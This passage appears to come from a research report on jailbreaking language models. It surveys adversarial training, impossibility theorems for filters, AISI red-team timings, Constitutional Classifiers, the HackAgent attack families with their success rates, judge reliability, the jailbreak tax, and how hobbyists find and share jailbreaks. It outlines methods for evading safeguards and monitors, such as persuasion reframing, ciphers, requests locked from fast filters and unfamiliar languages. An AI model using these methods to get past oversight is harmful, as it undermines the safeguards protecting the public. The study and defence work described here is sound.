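Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different access rules. A request to write code that exploits a software flaw draws on the same knowledge in both. Fable 5's safeguards should block that request, while a vetted security team can get help with it from Mythos 5. A serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would in effect give an ordinary account some of the capabilities Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5 users.

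The successors to these models give a rough idea of how much the stricter rule affects ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Since the models are identical, the difference presumably comes mostly from safeguards that handed some tasks to a weaker model.

Applicants to OpenAI's programme for security researchers go through a government ID check and the kind of identity checks that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, and those who do not use one return to standard access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the aim as reducing friction for defenders. Members still have to follow the usage policies, which forbid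 creating malware, stealing data and testing systems without authorisation.

These checks establish identity much better than intent. The bookshop could ask for a receipt before discussing a novel's ending, but the buyer might not have finished the book, or might be a prankster. Likewise, a qualified researcher may misuse a model or have their account stolen, though the passkey makes theft harder.

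Verification also excludes people. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations at launch. Moussouris complains that most defenders will never qualify for such access, and this applies to any scheme that relies on credentials. Verification can also be too slow or imprecise for what needs to be checked, which is why Anthropic had to shut out everyone when the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5.

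Still, trusted access weakens the argument for "never". Once professionals have another way to get the content, the developer can refuse it to everyone on the public service while blocking less legitimate work. The public model still has the ability, though, so the developer also needs refusals that hold against every input. O'Brien and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by training a model without the dual-use knowledge and connecting it to a database of that knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. A jailbreak of the public service would then expose much less. This seems promising for facts and less so for skills, which are hard to put in a database.

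### Training on attacks

If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 100 tokens is

100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

Most possible inputs are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber any set of training examples. Developers use adversarial training to try to choose the examples well. Red-teamers or automated systems look for inputs that get past the model's refusals, and the developer trains the model to refuse those too, hoping it learns what the attacks have in common.

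Latent adversarial training, one of the methods O'Brien and colleagues tested, does not require a search for prompts that cause bad behaviour. The trainer disturbs the model's internal activations in ways that push it towards unwanted output, and trains it to behave well anyway. This is sensible because there are so many possible prompts, and all of them work through the activations. Adding this method to another defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, made little difference overall but tended to improve resistance to some prompt attacks. The scrambling defence also complemented data filtering, because it helped when someone supplied the filtered-out information in the conversation. None of the defences withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply that information.

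Training against attacks helps. Chua and colleagues' method, described earlier, cut average attack success more than fourfold in two small models. The usual risk is that the model learns to avoid the wrong thing, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done when it refused a harmless question because it was framed as role-play. A model that resists every known attack may also fail against a new one. Developers can't currently prove that no such attack exists, but that doesn't show that eliminating jailbreaks is impossible.

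### What the formal results prove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to show that it is impossible, at least for training alone. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

*P* gives the probability of any piece of text, *P*₋ is a badly behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the bad component before anyone types anything. The bookshop's chatbot, for example, might be a mixture of a discreet bookseller (*P*₊) and a gossip who gives away endings (*P*₋), with a very small *α*.

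A prompt acts as evidence about which of the two is speaking. Suppose a typical sentence in the prompt is *e*^*β* times as likely to come from the gossip as from the bookseller. After *n* such sentences, the odds that the gossip is speaking are roughly

[*α* / (1 − *α*)] × *e*^(*βn*).

However small *α* is, the odds eventually favour the gossip. To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad component's average score is never above some negative number *γ*. They prove that some prompt of

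*n* = (1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, for any positive *ε*.

For example, let *α* be about two in a billion, so log 1/*α* is 20, and let *β* be 10 and *ε* be 0.1. Then *n* is about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Wolf and colleagues estimated values in this range for Llama models on traits such as agreeableness. Making the gossip a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence, and generating 100 replies and keeping the best-behaved one would add about half a sentence. A protective system prompt does better under some extra assumptions, because the attacker's prompt then has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

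In an experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat, behaviour got worse at about the predicted rate. The researchers couldn't extract an actual bad component from the model, so they substituted a copy trained to behave badly.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem needs more than *α* > 0, although they summarise it as applying to any behaviour with a nonzero probability. The bad component has to stay bad after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one by at least *β* however long the text gets. A model that occasionally slips for unrelated reasons might contain no such component. The theorem also assumes fixed weights and no outside filters, and it scores behaviour one sentence at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that a jailbreak can produce a long, accurate technical answer. It proves that jailbreaks can't be fully eliminated from models that fit its description, but nobody knows how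 well today's models fit it.

A developer might respond by putting filters around the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on this approach. Let *G* be a source of varied, innocent prompts. They show that there is a model *M*′ and a malicious source *G*′ whose prompts get harmful output from *M*′, such that for every filter *F* that runs significantly faster than *M*′,

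Pr[*F* blocks a prompt from *G*′] ≈ Pr[*F* blocks a prompt from *G*].

A filter that lets the innocent prompts through must therefore let nearly all the malicious ones through as well.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example is to compute

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means squaring *r* over and over, *t* times, and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. The setter knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n* and can use them as a shortcut. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. In the proof, a harmful request is locked behind such a puzzle inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to open it, but the filter doesn't. It's as if a junior assistant had ten seconds to check each letter that the bookseller then spent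 an hour reading.

This shows that some model defeats every fast filter, a much weaker result than showing that every model does. Ball and colleagues designed *M*′ to unlock hidden requests and act on them, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on programs on the Ethereum blockchain in which thieves stole more than $60 million. Attackers can already exploit a more ordinary version of the problem by communicating with a model in a language that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. A better monitor would fix that, though it would cost more to run.

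Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check replies, even those with more computing power than the model. This limit matters only when harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a cost-cutting business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

They conclude that safety can't come entirely from filters outside the model. Current practice already partly reflects this, since the first stage of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards reads the main model's internal activity. The theorem about fast outside filters doesn't cover this kind of detector, so it doesn't show that one must fail.

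### Bans and rapid patches

The premise that attackers adapt leaves out the fact that the developer of a closed model can adapt too. How much this matters becomes clearer from a calculation about persistence. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. If one prompt in a thousand always works and the others never do, somebody who keeps resending a bad prompt will never succeed. Somebody who learns from each refusal may have a much better than 63% chance. The developer is also learning, and may notice the failed attempts. If it bans the account after 50 of them, the 63% chance falls to about 5%.

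An attacker with 20 accounts would be back to 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance of success. This is a realistic worry, because Anthropic says people who want to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Bans work best when accounts are hard to create, which again means asking honest users to prove who they are.

Spotting suspicious patterns also requires keeping records. VKTR, a news site, reported that Anthropic would retain all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect jailbreaks spread over several requests. Anthropic said it wouldn't train on the data, but retention is still awkward for businesses with confidential material. Anthropic has since developed a system in which business customers store the records themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. It planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026,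 and to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention in the meantime.

A patch can stop a known technique quickly. Anthropic's fix for the method in Amazon's report took less than three weeks, though it caused more false alarms. Anthropic has also set up a programme for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has promised to start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe kind as soon as it confirms the severity.

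All of this depends on the developer finding out about the jailbreak. One that spreads on social media may not last long, while one that a careful attacker uses rarely and keeps secret could keep working for months.

Safeguards that eventually fail can still be worth having. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so even perfect safeguards on today's leading models wouldn't contain a dangerous ability permanently. They would delay its spread, and defenders could use this delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", to use the ability first and prepare for its misuse. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If the buffer lasts that long, a jailbreak that takes attackers a year to find may make little difference,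 because open models would already have the same ability.

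## What deployed models withstand and what a jailbreak yields

Safeguards that only delay misuse are more useful the longer they hold. The UK AI Security Institute estimates this delay by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which in these tests means a method that works across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested, but some systems took much longer than others.

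### The institute's timings

The institute mainly compares two unnamed leading models, released six months apart, that both had safeguards against biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Getting past the second model's safeguards took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, gave more timings in a talk. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time a "pretty rough metric", but the differences are large:

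| What differed | Faster to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Subject of the request, same model | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The gap between subjects within one model is almost as large as the gap between the two generations. A figure like "seven hours" therefore describes a model's defences on one subject, and the same model may be easy to jailbreak on another. According to Davies, this is why a developer can report strong safeguards at launch and people on social media can post toxic output from the same model soon after. Both accounts are accurate because they concern different requests. The institute found that even within a single category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests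 without any jailbreak.

The fortyfold increase may understate how much the defences improved, because the institute's experts keep learning and are better prepared when they attack later models. The testers also sometimes have help that outsiders lack. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards and some enforcement during testing so that the testers could study the parts separately. A malicious user would have none of this help and might lose their account partway through. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

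More capable models resist attacks only slightly better. The institute compared models' resistance in a public competition, where people attacked AI agents, with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097), far too little to explain a fortyfold improvement. The institute attributes most of the improvement to how much work a company puts into its defences. That also fits the gap between developers, which FAR.AI found to be more than a hundredfold when it ranked four models by the cost of a jailbreak in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

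The institute's more recent results on cybersecurity are less encouraging. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. Safeguards may be harder to build for cybersecurity partly because help with it has so many legitimate uses.

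### Constitutional Classifiers

The progress on biology followed several new layers of defence, including Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic had language models use these rules to generate many examples of allowed and disallowed content, then trained two classifiers on the examples. One classifier read the user's input, and the other read the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

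A bookshop's constitution might allow questions about a novel's setting but forbid naming the culprit. The developer could then generate thousands of questions and replies of each kind, including some in Icelandic and some framed as fiction. If customers found a new way to ask for the culprit's name, the developer could add it to the examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the chatbot.

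Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak by the strict ten-question standard described earlier. But the early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. On 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Anthropic generated, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

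The version that went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak refused too much, and the low refusal rate belongs to its replacement. When Anthropic let the public attack a protected model in February 2025, four participants got through all eight questions within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The original output classifier read only the reply, but some replies are harmful only in context. "It was the son" reveals nothing unless you know that the customer asked who the murderer was. The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

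Running a large exchange classifier on all traffic would take a lot of computing, so a lighter check screens everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious. The system also uses probes of the main model's internal activity, as Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards do. Anthropic reports that the system uses one-fortieth as much computing as its baseline exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. That is about 500 of every million requests, compared with an extra 3,800 for the 2025 version. Anthropic's red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the new system and found it strongly resistant to universal jailbreaks.

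Some further evidence suggests that ordinary jailbreaks fail against these classifiers. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on models protected by the classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing through. However, in February 2026 the institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems, including Anthropic's.

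### How well models refuse by themselves

Classifiers cover only the subjects a developer trains them on, and they can miss things, so it still matters whether the model behind them refuses.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company. The share of requests not refused thus fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

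How well the 91.5% figure predicts resistance to future attacks depends on where the test prompts came from. OpenAI retests its models on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and also runs new automated attacks. If the figure comes mostly from the older jailbreaks, it measures how well OpenAI has patched known problems, and a new attack might succeed considerably more often.

A newer version of a model can also refuse less reliably than an older one. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release in November 2026. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused SecureBio's test requests for help with evading biological screening, although a comparable early version of GPT-6 Astra had refused (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all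 of the requests.

Variants with full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so a customer would probably never have seen the problem. This is a good argument both for having several layers and for testing them separately. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have missed that the model behind the classifiers had mostly stopped refusing.

### The HackAgent study

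The institute's timings show how long an expert needs to jailbreak a system. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) instead measures how often a cheap automated attack gets a harmful answer to a particular request. It tests three Anthropic models with HackAgent, an open-source tool in which one AI model attacks another.

Franco, who heads an AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, cybersecurity and privacy. The attacking model was an open-weight model with its refusals removed. It used four families of attack:

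- **Tree search.** The attacker writes several versions of a prompt, scores the replies, and develops the promising versions further.
- **Iterative rewriting.** The attacker reads each refusal and revises a single prompt in response.
- **One-shot persuasion.** The attacker reframes the request once, using persuasion techniques like those that Zeng and colleagues catalogued, and gets no feedback.
- **Fixed disguises.** A program applies a ready-made encoding or template to the request.

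A panel of five leading models from five companies then reviewed every apparent success. Franco counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of them judged the reply harmful. The success rates were:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
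| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The last row shows a change since 2023, when Wei and colleagues could get harmful answers out of GPT-4 with a standard encoding. Here, nearly 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises against each of two models produced 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. Developers seem to have largely closed these well-known gaps. The attacks that still worked mostly reframed the request, and they usually succeeded within the first step or two.

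Success rates of a few percent can still produce many harmful replies. Across the study, the panel confirmed 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.1 was tested against only two of the four families.

Fable 5 did best on the two families tested on all three models, with 2.72%, followed by Opus 4.8 with 5.76% and Fable 5.1, the newest, with 8.19%. The order varied by subject. Opus 4.8 was much weaker than the other two on cybersecurity, while Fable 5, the most robust overall, was the weakest on misinformation.

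Part of Fable 5's advantage came from how often it returned nothing at all. It gave some reply to 56.1% of these attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. One can split a success rate into two factors:

success rate = share of attempts answered × success rate among the answered.

For tree search, this gives 84.1% × 10.13% ≈ 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 51.5% × 9.74% ≈ 5.0% for Fable 5. When the models did answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against both. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better under tree search largely because it declined to engage more often.

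That is true, but safeguards are meant to decline harmful requests. Doing so would be a fault only if Fable 5 also turned away many harmless requests, which this study didn't test. Fable 5 launched with an unusually wide safety margin that Anthropic later narrowed, so some of the difference probably reflects caution more than better judgement.

The differences under one-shot persuasion remained when Franco counted only answered attempts, with rates of 3.07% for Opus 4.8, 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1. Franco considers this the study's most important result and a real step backwards for Fable 5.1.

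The campaign against Fable 5.1 came some months later and used a newer attacking model, which Franco acknowledges is a serious complication. Franco gives reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap. A stronger attacker should have done better across the board, but the gap was far larger for persuasion than for tree search, and Fable 5.1 was safer than Fable 5 on child safety under tree search (5.49% against 10.17%).

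These reasons help, but the first is weaker than it looks. A one-shot attack depends on how well the attacker writes its only prompt, whereas tree search gives a mediocre writer several chances. A better writer could therefore improve persuasion much more than it improves search. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco hasn't done it. Until someone does, the direction of the change seems more credible than its size.

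The study also left out the system prompts, output filters and account monitoring of a finished product, which would presumably lower all these rates. On the other hand, it may have undercounted harmful replies, because the judges reviewed only replies that a first, quicker scorer had flagged.

Experts can jailbreak every system, while an automated attack fails more than nine times in ten. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The institute's experts need to find one method that works reliably, and they can spend hours refining it. HackAgent starts afresh on each of thousands of requests and stops trying fairly quickly. A low success rate in this kind of automated test therefore doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

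### Judging success

All of these rates depend on somebody, or more often some AI model, deciding which replies count. Franco's five judges disagreed a lot. Of 6,840 flagged replies, GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The number of votes required therefore makes a big difference:

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
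| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 comes out best under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, but three times better if the vote must be unanimous. Any claim about which of those two is safer should therefore include the voting rule used.

An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges and a majority vote. One judge was so lenient that it approved 99% to 100% of attempts, so an attempt generally needed only one more vote to count as a success. That version reported that the strongest attack worked on about 11% of requests to Opus 4.8. The stricter panel reduced this to 8.52%.

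A lenient judge distorts the results most for well-defended models, where its mistakes can outnumber the real jailbreaks. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to the bookshop's chatbot and 20 of them actually get the ending. If the judge recognises all 20 but also wrongly counts 5% of the other 980 replies as successes, it adds 49 false successes, and the tester reports a rate of 6.9% instead of 2%. For a chatbot that actually revealed the ending 500 times, the same judge would add only 25 false successes, for a reported rate of 52.5% instead of 50%.

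Judges can go wrong by trusting how a reply begins. Older automated judges tended to give high scores to replies that opened with agreement, even if nothing harmful followed. Franco also found the reverse in a small manual sample, where about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened by refusing or warning the user and then supplied what the user wanted. Somebody who read only the first line would record such a reply as a refusal. For example, a chatbot might say that it never discusses endings and then list the murderer's name and motive as things to avoid mentioning to friends.

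It is harder to tell whether an answer is correct. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* tested judges on 154 replies in which a model deliberately gave wrong information while appearing helpful. None should count as a success for someone who wants a usable answer, but five existing judging methods accepted between 57.1% and 95.5% of them. The paper's own method, which breaks a reply into steps and checks each one against web sources, still accepted 42.2%. The researchers didn't separately verify that every reply was wrong, so some of these acceptances may have been right.

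The paper also tested whether judges notice when instructions come in an impossible order. The researchers rearranged the steps in 137 harmless how-to guides so that at least one step came before something it depended on. Three of the five existing judges changed their verdict on fewer than 17% of the guides they had originally accepted. The paper's own judge, applied to samples from four public benchmarks, rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of the recorded successes on three of them.

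In most of those cases the model presumably still did not refuse, but a success rate that counts every non-refusal can greatly exaggerate how much useful information an attacker would get.

### The jailbreak tax

Even a judge that checks facts can't tell how good the answer would have been without the jailbreak. A long and confusing prompt may get past a model's refusals and also make it reason badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

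jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*.

*B* is the share of questions that the model gets right when nothing stops it from answering. *J* is the share it gets right under the jailbreak, counting only the questions on which the jailbreak worked.

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot, without its rule against spoilers, can correctly name the murderer in 80 of 100 novels. With the rule in place, a customer's jailbreak gets it to name somebody in 90 of the 100, and 54 of those answers are right. Then *B* is 80% and *J* is 54/90, or 60%, so the tax is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%. The attack success rate is 90%, but the customer learns the true ending of only 54 novels and has no easy way to tell which ones.

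Measuring the jailbreak tax requires questions that a model refuses and that have known answers. Nikolić and colleagues got such questions by making models refuse harmless ones. They used the system prompt to tell some models to refuse mathematics or biology, and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing refusals and rewrote school maths problems to sound sinister, for example by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb. As a control, they also rewrote the problems with unicorns and other harmless oddities, to check that strange wording alone wasn't lowering accuracy.

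Of the eight kinds of jailbreak tested, some barely reduced the model's accuracy, while the worst cut it by up to 92% on maths problems. The largest drop was 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose refusals came from its own safety training. In one case, a problem the model could solve was reworded to compare the loads of two drug couriers, and the model answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. How often a jailbreak worked did not reliably predict how much it reduced accuracy. Larger models didn't lose less accuracy either, in a comparison of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

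In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's performance after a jailbreak, shrinks as models become more capable. Developers of newer models therefore can't count on it as an extra safeguard against attackers who get past the refusals.

Researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

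The main reason seems to be that many of the prompts were hard to read, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used some kind of cipher. A weak model spends much of its effort decoding the question and may misread it before starting to answer, while a stronger model decodes it without much trouble. In a check of three of the models, success at decoding correlated closely with correct answers (0.793).

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from attacks in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the prompt. The 2026 study tested only jailbreaks with fixed templates, which needed no second model. The three Llama models also belong to one generation from 2024, whereas the Claude models span a wider and more recent range of ability. Zhu and colleagues give good evidence that strong models handle difficult formats well, but not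 that the heavy losses from rewritten prompts have gone away.

This affects how to read the HackAgent results, because tree search and iterative rewriting both work by rewriting prompts. Franco's judges decided whether replies were harmful, but nobody measured how much the attacks reduced the replies' accuracy. Some of the confirmed replies may be considerably worse than the same model could have written.

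The studies also measure slightly different things. Nikolić and colleagues leave refusals out of the tax, as the formula requires. Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all the questions, so if a suspicious-looking prompt made a model refuse a harmless question, the refusal would count as lost accuracy and could make the tax look larger than it is. Keeping the best of ten phrasings may make it look smaller, since a real attacker has no answer key and can't be sure which phrasing worked best. All the questions were harmless, and the researchers assume the losses would be similar on dangerous ones.

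Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make a model less accurate when they argue that it is safe to release. This seems right for leading models and short questions. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack they tested, and the universal jailbreaks found by the UK AI Security Institute also reduced models' accuracy only slightly.

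Jailbreaks can reduce performance more on longer and harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task that Opus 4.6 had to carry out as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even though the researchers used a version of the model trained only to be helpful. This may be because a small mistake early in a long task can spoil everything that follows. But the cyber jailbreaks that the institute found for GPT-5.6 also worked during long agentic tasks, and according to Penligent they appeared to leave the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks intact. So developers can't assume a large loss of performance on agentic tasks either, at least when the attacker is an expert.

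## How experienced users find jailbreaks

In late 2022, very few people attacked language models for a living, and those who were good at it mostly did it in their own time and posted the results online. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The models have changed a lot since, but the interviews still give an unusually full account of how people work out why a model refuses and what might change its answer.

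### Who they were and why they did it

Inie and colleagues contacted the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included a game designer, an artist, several academics, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and a person who handled inventory at a weed farm. Some worked at Microsoft or Google. Most were men, and their education ranged from high school to a PhD.

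*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, the survey described earlier, found a similar imbalance. Women made up 42.2% of the chatbot users but only 26% of those who had jailbroken a chatbot. Very new and very long-standing users jailbroke chatbots more often than people in between.

Most of the 28 interviewees were curious or having fun. One would start with an idle question about whether a model would do something, and then get "trapped for an hour or two". Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models in public. One wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Others had practical reasons, such as getting a job in the field or writing a popular post.

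Inie and colleagues call the activity "LLM red teaming" and define it as non-malicious. This partly reflects how they recruited participants, since they looked for people who shared jailbreaks openly and acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. Many of their interviewees mainly wanted to see whether they could get forbidden content, while the malicious users in the Talos logs wanted the content itself.

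### Working out why a model refuses

The interviewees couldn't see inside the models, so they relied on metaphors. The most common was a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to get past. Many also talked about pushing the model in some direction or backing it into a corner. A few described its morality as "baked" in. Someone who thinks of a refusal as a wall will look for a gap in it, while someone who thinks of morality as baked in will expect the refusal to come from the model's own reading of the request. Both views are partly right about today's systems, which have classifiers around the model as well as trained refusals.

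Some people gave up on explanations and called the work magic or alchemy. One said this helped keep him honest, because it reminded him that he was playing with something he didn't understand.

The interviewees revised their guesses mainly by reading the models' replies. One wrote his prompts as if for a diligent person who wasn't allowed to ask questions, then looked for problems in the result and traced each one back to its cause. Inie and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Donald Schön's "reflection-in-action", in which a practitioner treats each case as unique and experiments while working on it.

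A model may make up the secret it seems to reveal, though, so some interviewees practised on setups where they had written the system prompt themselves. An enthusiast could build a copy of the bookshop's chatbot, give it an invented ending to protect, and tell immediately whether it had leaked that ending or made one up.

Apart from the professionals, most people spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Most kept no organised record of what they had tried, though many thought they should. One person said that much of the skill was making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". This skill is hard to write down, so it is hard to teach or measure.

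Users' experience may not show in the text of their jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used over 2 million conversations to compare jailbreaks with ordinary chats on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability. The differences were mostly negligible, and specialist communities looked much like the general public. Creo and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks get.

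That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic. That measure would include plain insults and miss a customer who politely lies to the bookshop. Choosing a short, simple message can also take a lot of experience.

People sometimes find a jailbreak by accident. In 2025 a safety researcher wrote a prompt to generate transcripts of misbehaving AI agents for testing monitors. With minor changes, the prompt also worked as a jailbreak on several leading models.

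### What they tried

Inie and colleagues sorted the approaches people described into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in five groups:

| Group | Strategies | What the attacker works on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | The form of the request, such as its style or encoding |
| Rhetoric | 2 | Arguments and social pressure, much as with a person |
| Possible worlds | 2 | An imagined setting with different rules |
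| Fictionalising | 3 | The genre of the reply, or the character who gives it |
| Stratagems | 2 | The model's own workings, such as the randomness in its replies |

Most of this overlaps with the patterns described earlier. The last group differs because it mostly gives the model no new reason to help. It depends on knowing how chat models behave, such as how much their replies vary.

The taxonomy records what people tried and doesn't measure how often each approach worked.

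### How prompts spread in 2023

Many interviewees got ideas from each other's posts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this sharing on a much larger scale in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based mostly on how users had labelled them.

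Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. But the 28 accounts averaged only nine prompts each, or about 250 in total, so most of the collection came from less persistent users.

Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families lasted 42 days and came from two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and came from 24 accounts. This is probably because people copied and varied the prompts that worked and forgot the rest.

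New families of jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites about 23 days later. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it in public, to avoid detection.

The researchers then tested prompts from the 11 largest families on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy disallowed. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time on average, and nearly always with the best prompt. But it answered 41% of the time without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks added less than the average suggests. The questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which it often gave without a jailbreak. The effect was much clearer for questions about illegal activity, where jailbreaks raised the answer rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

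Five of the prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

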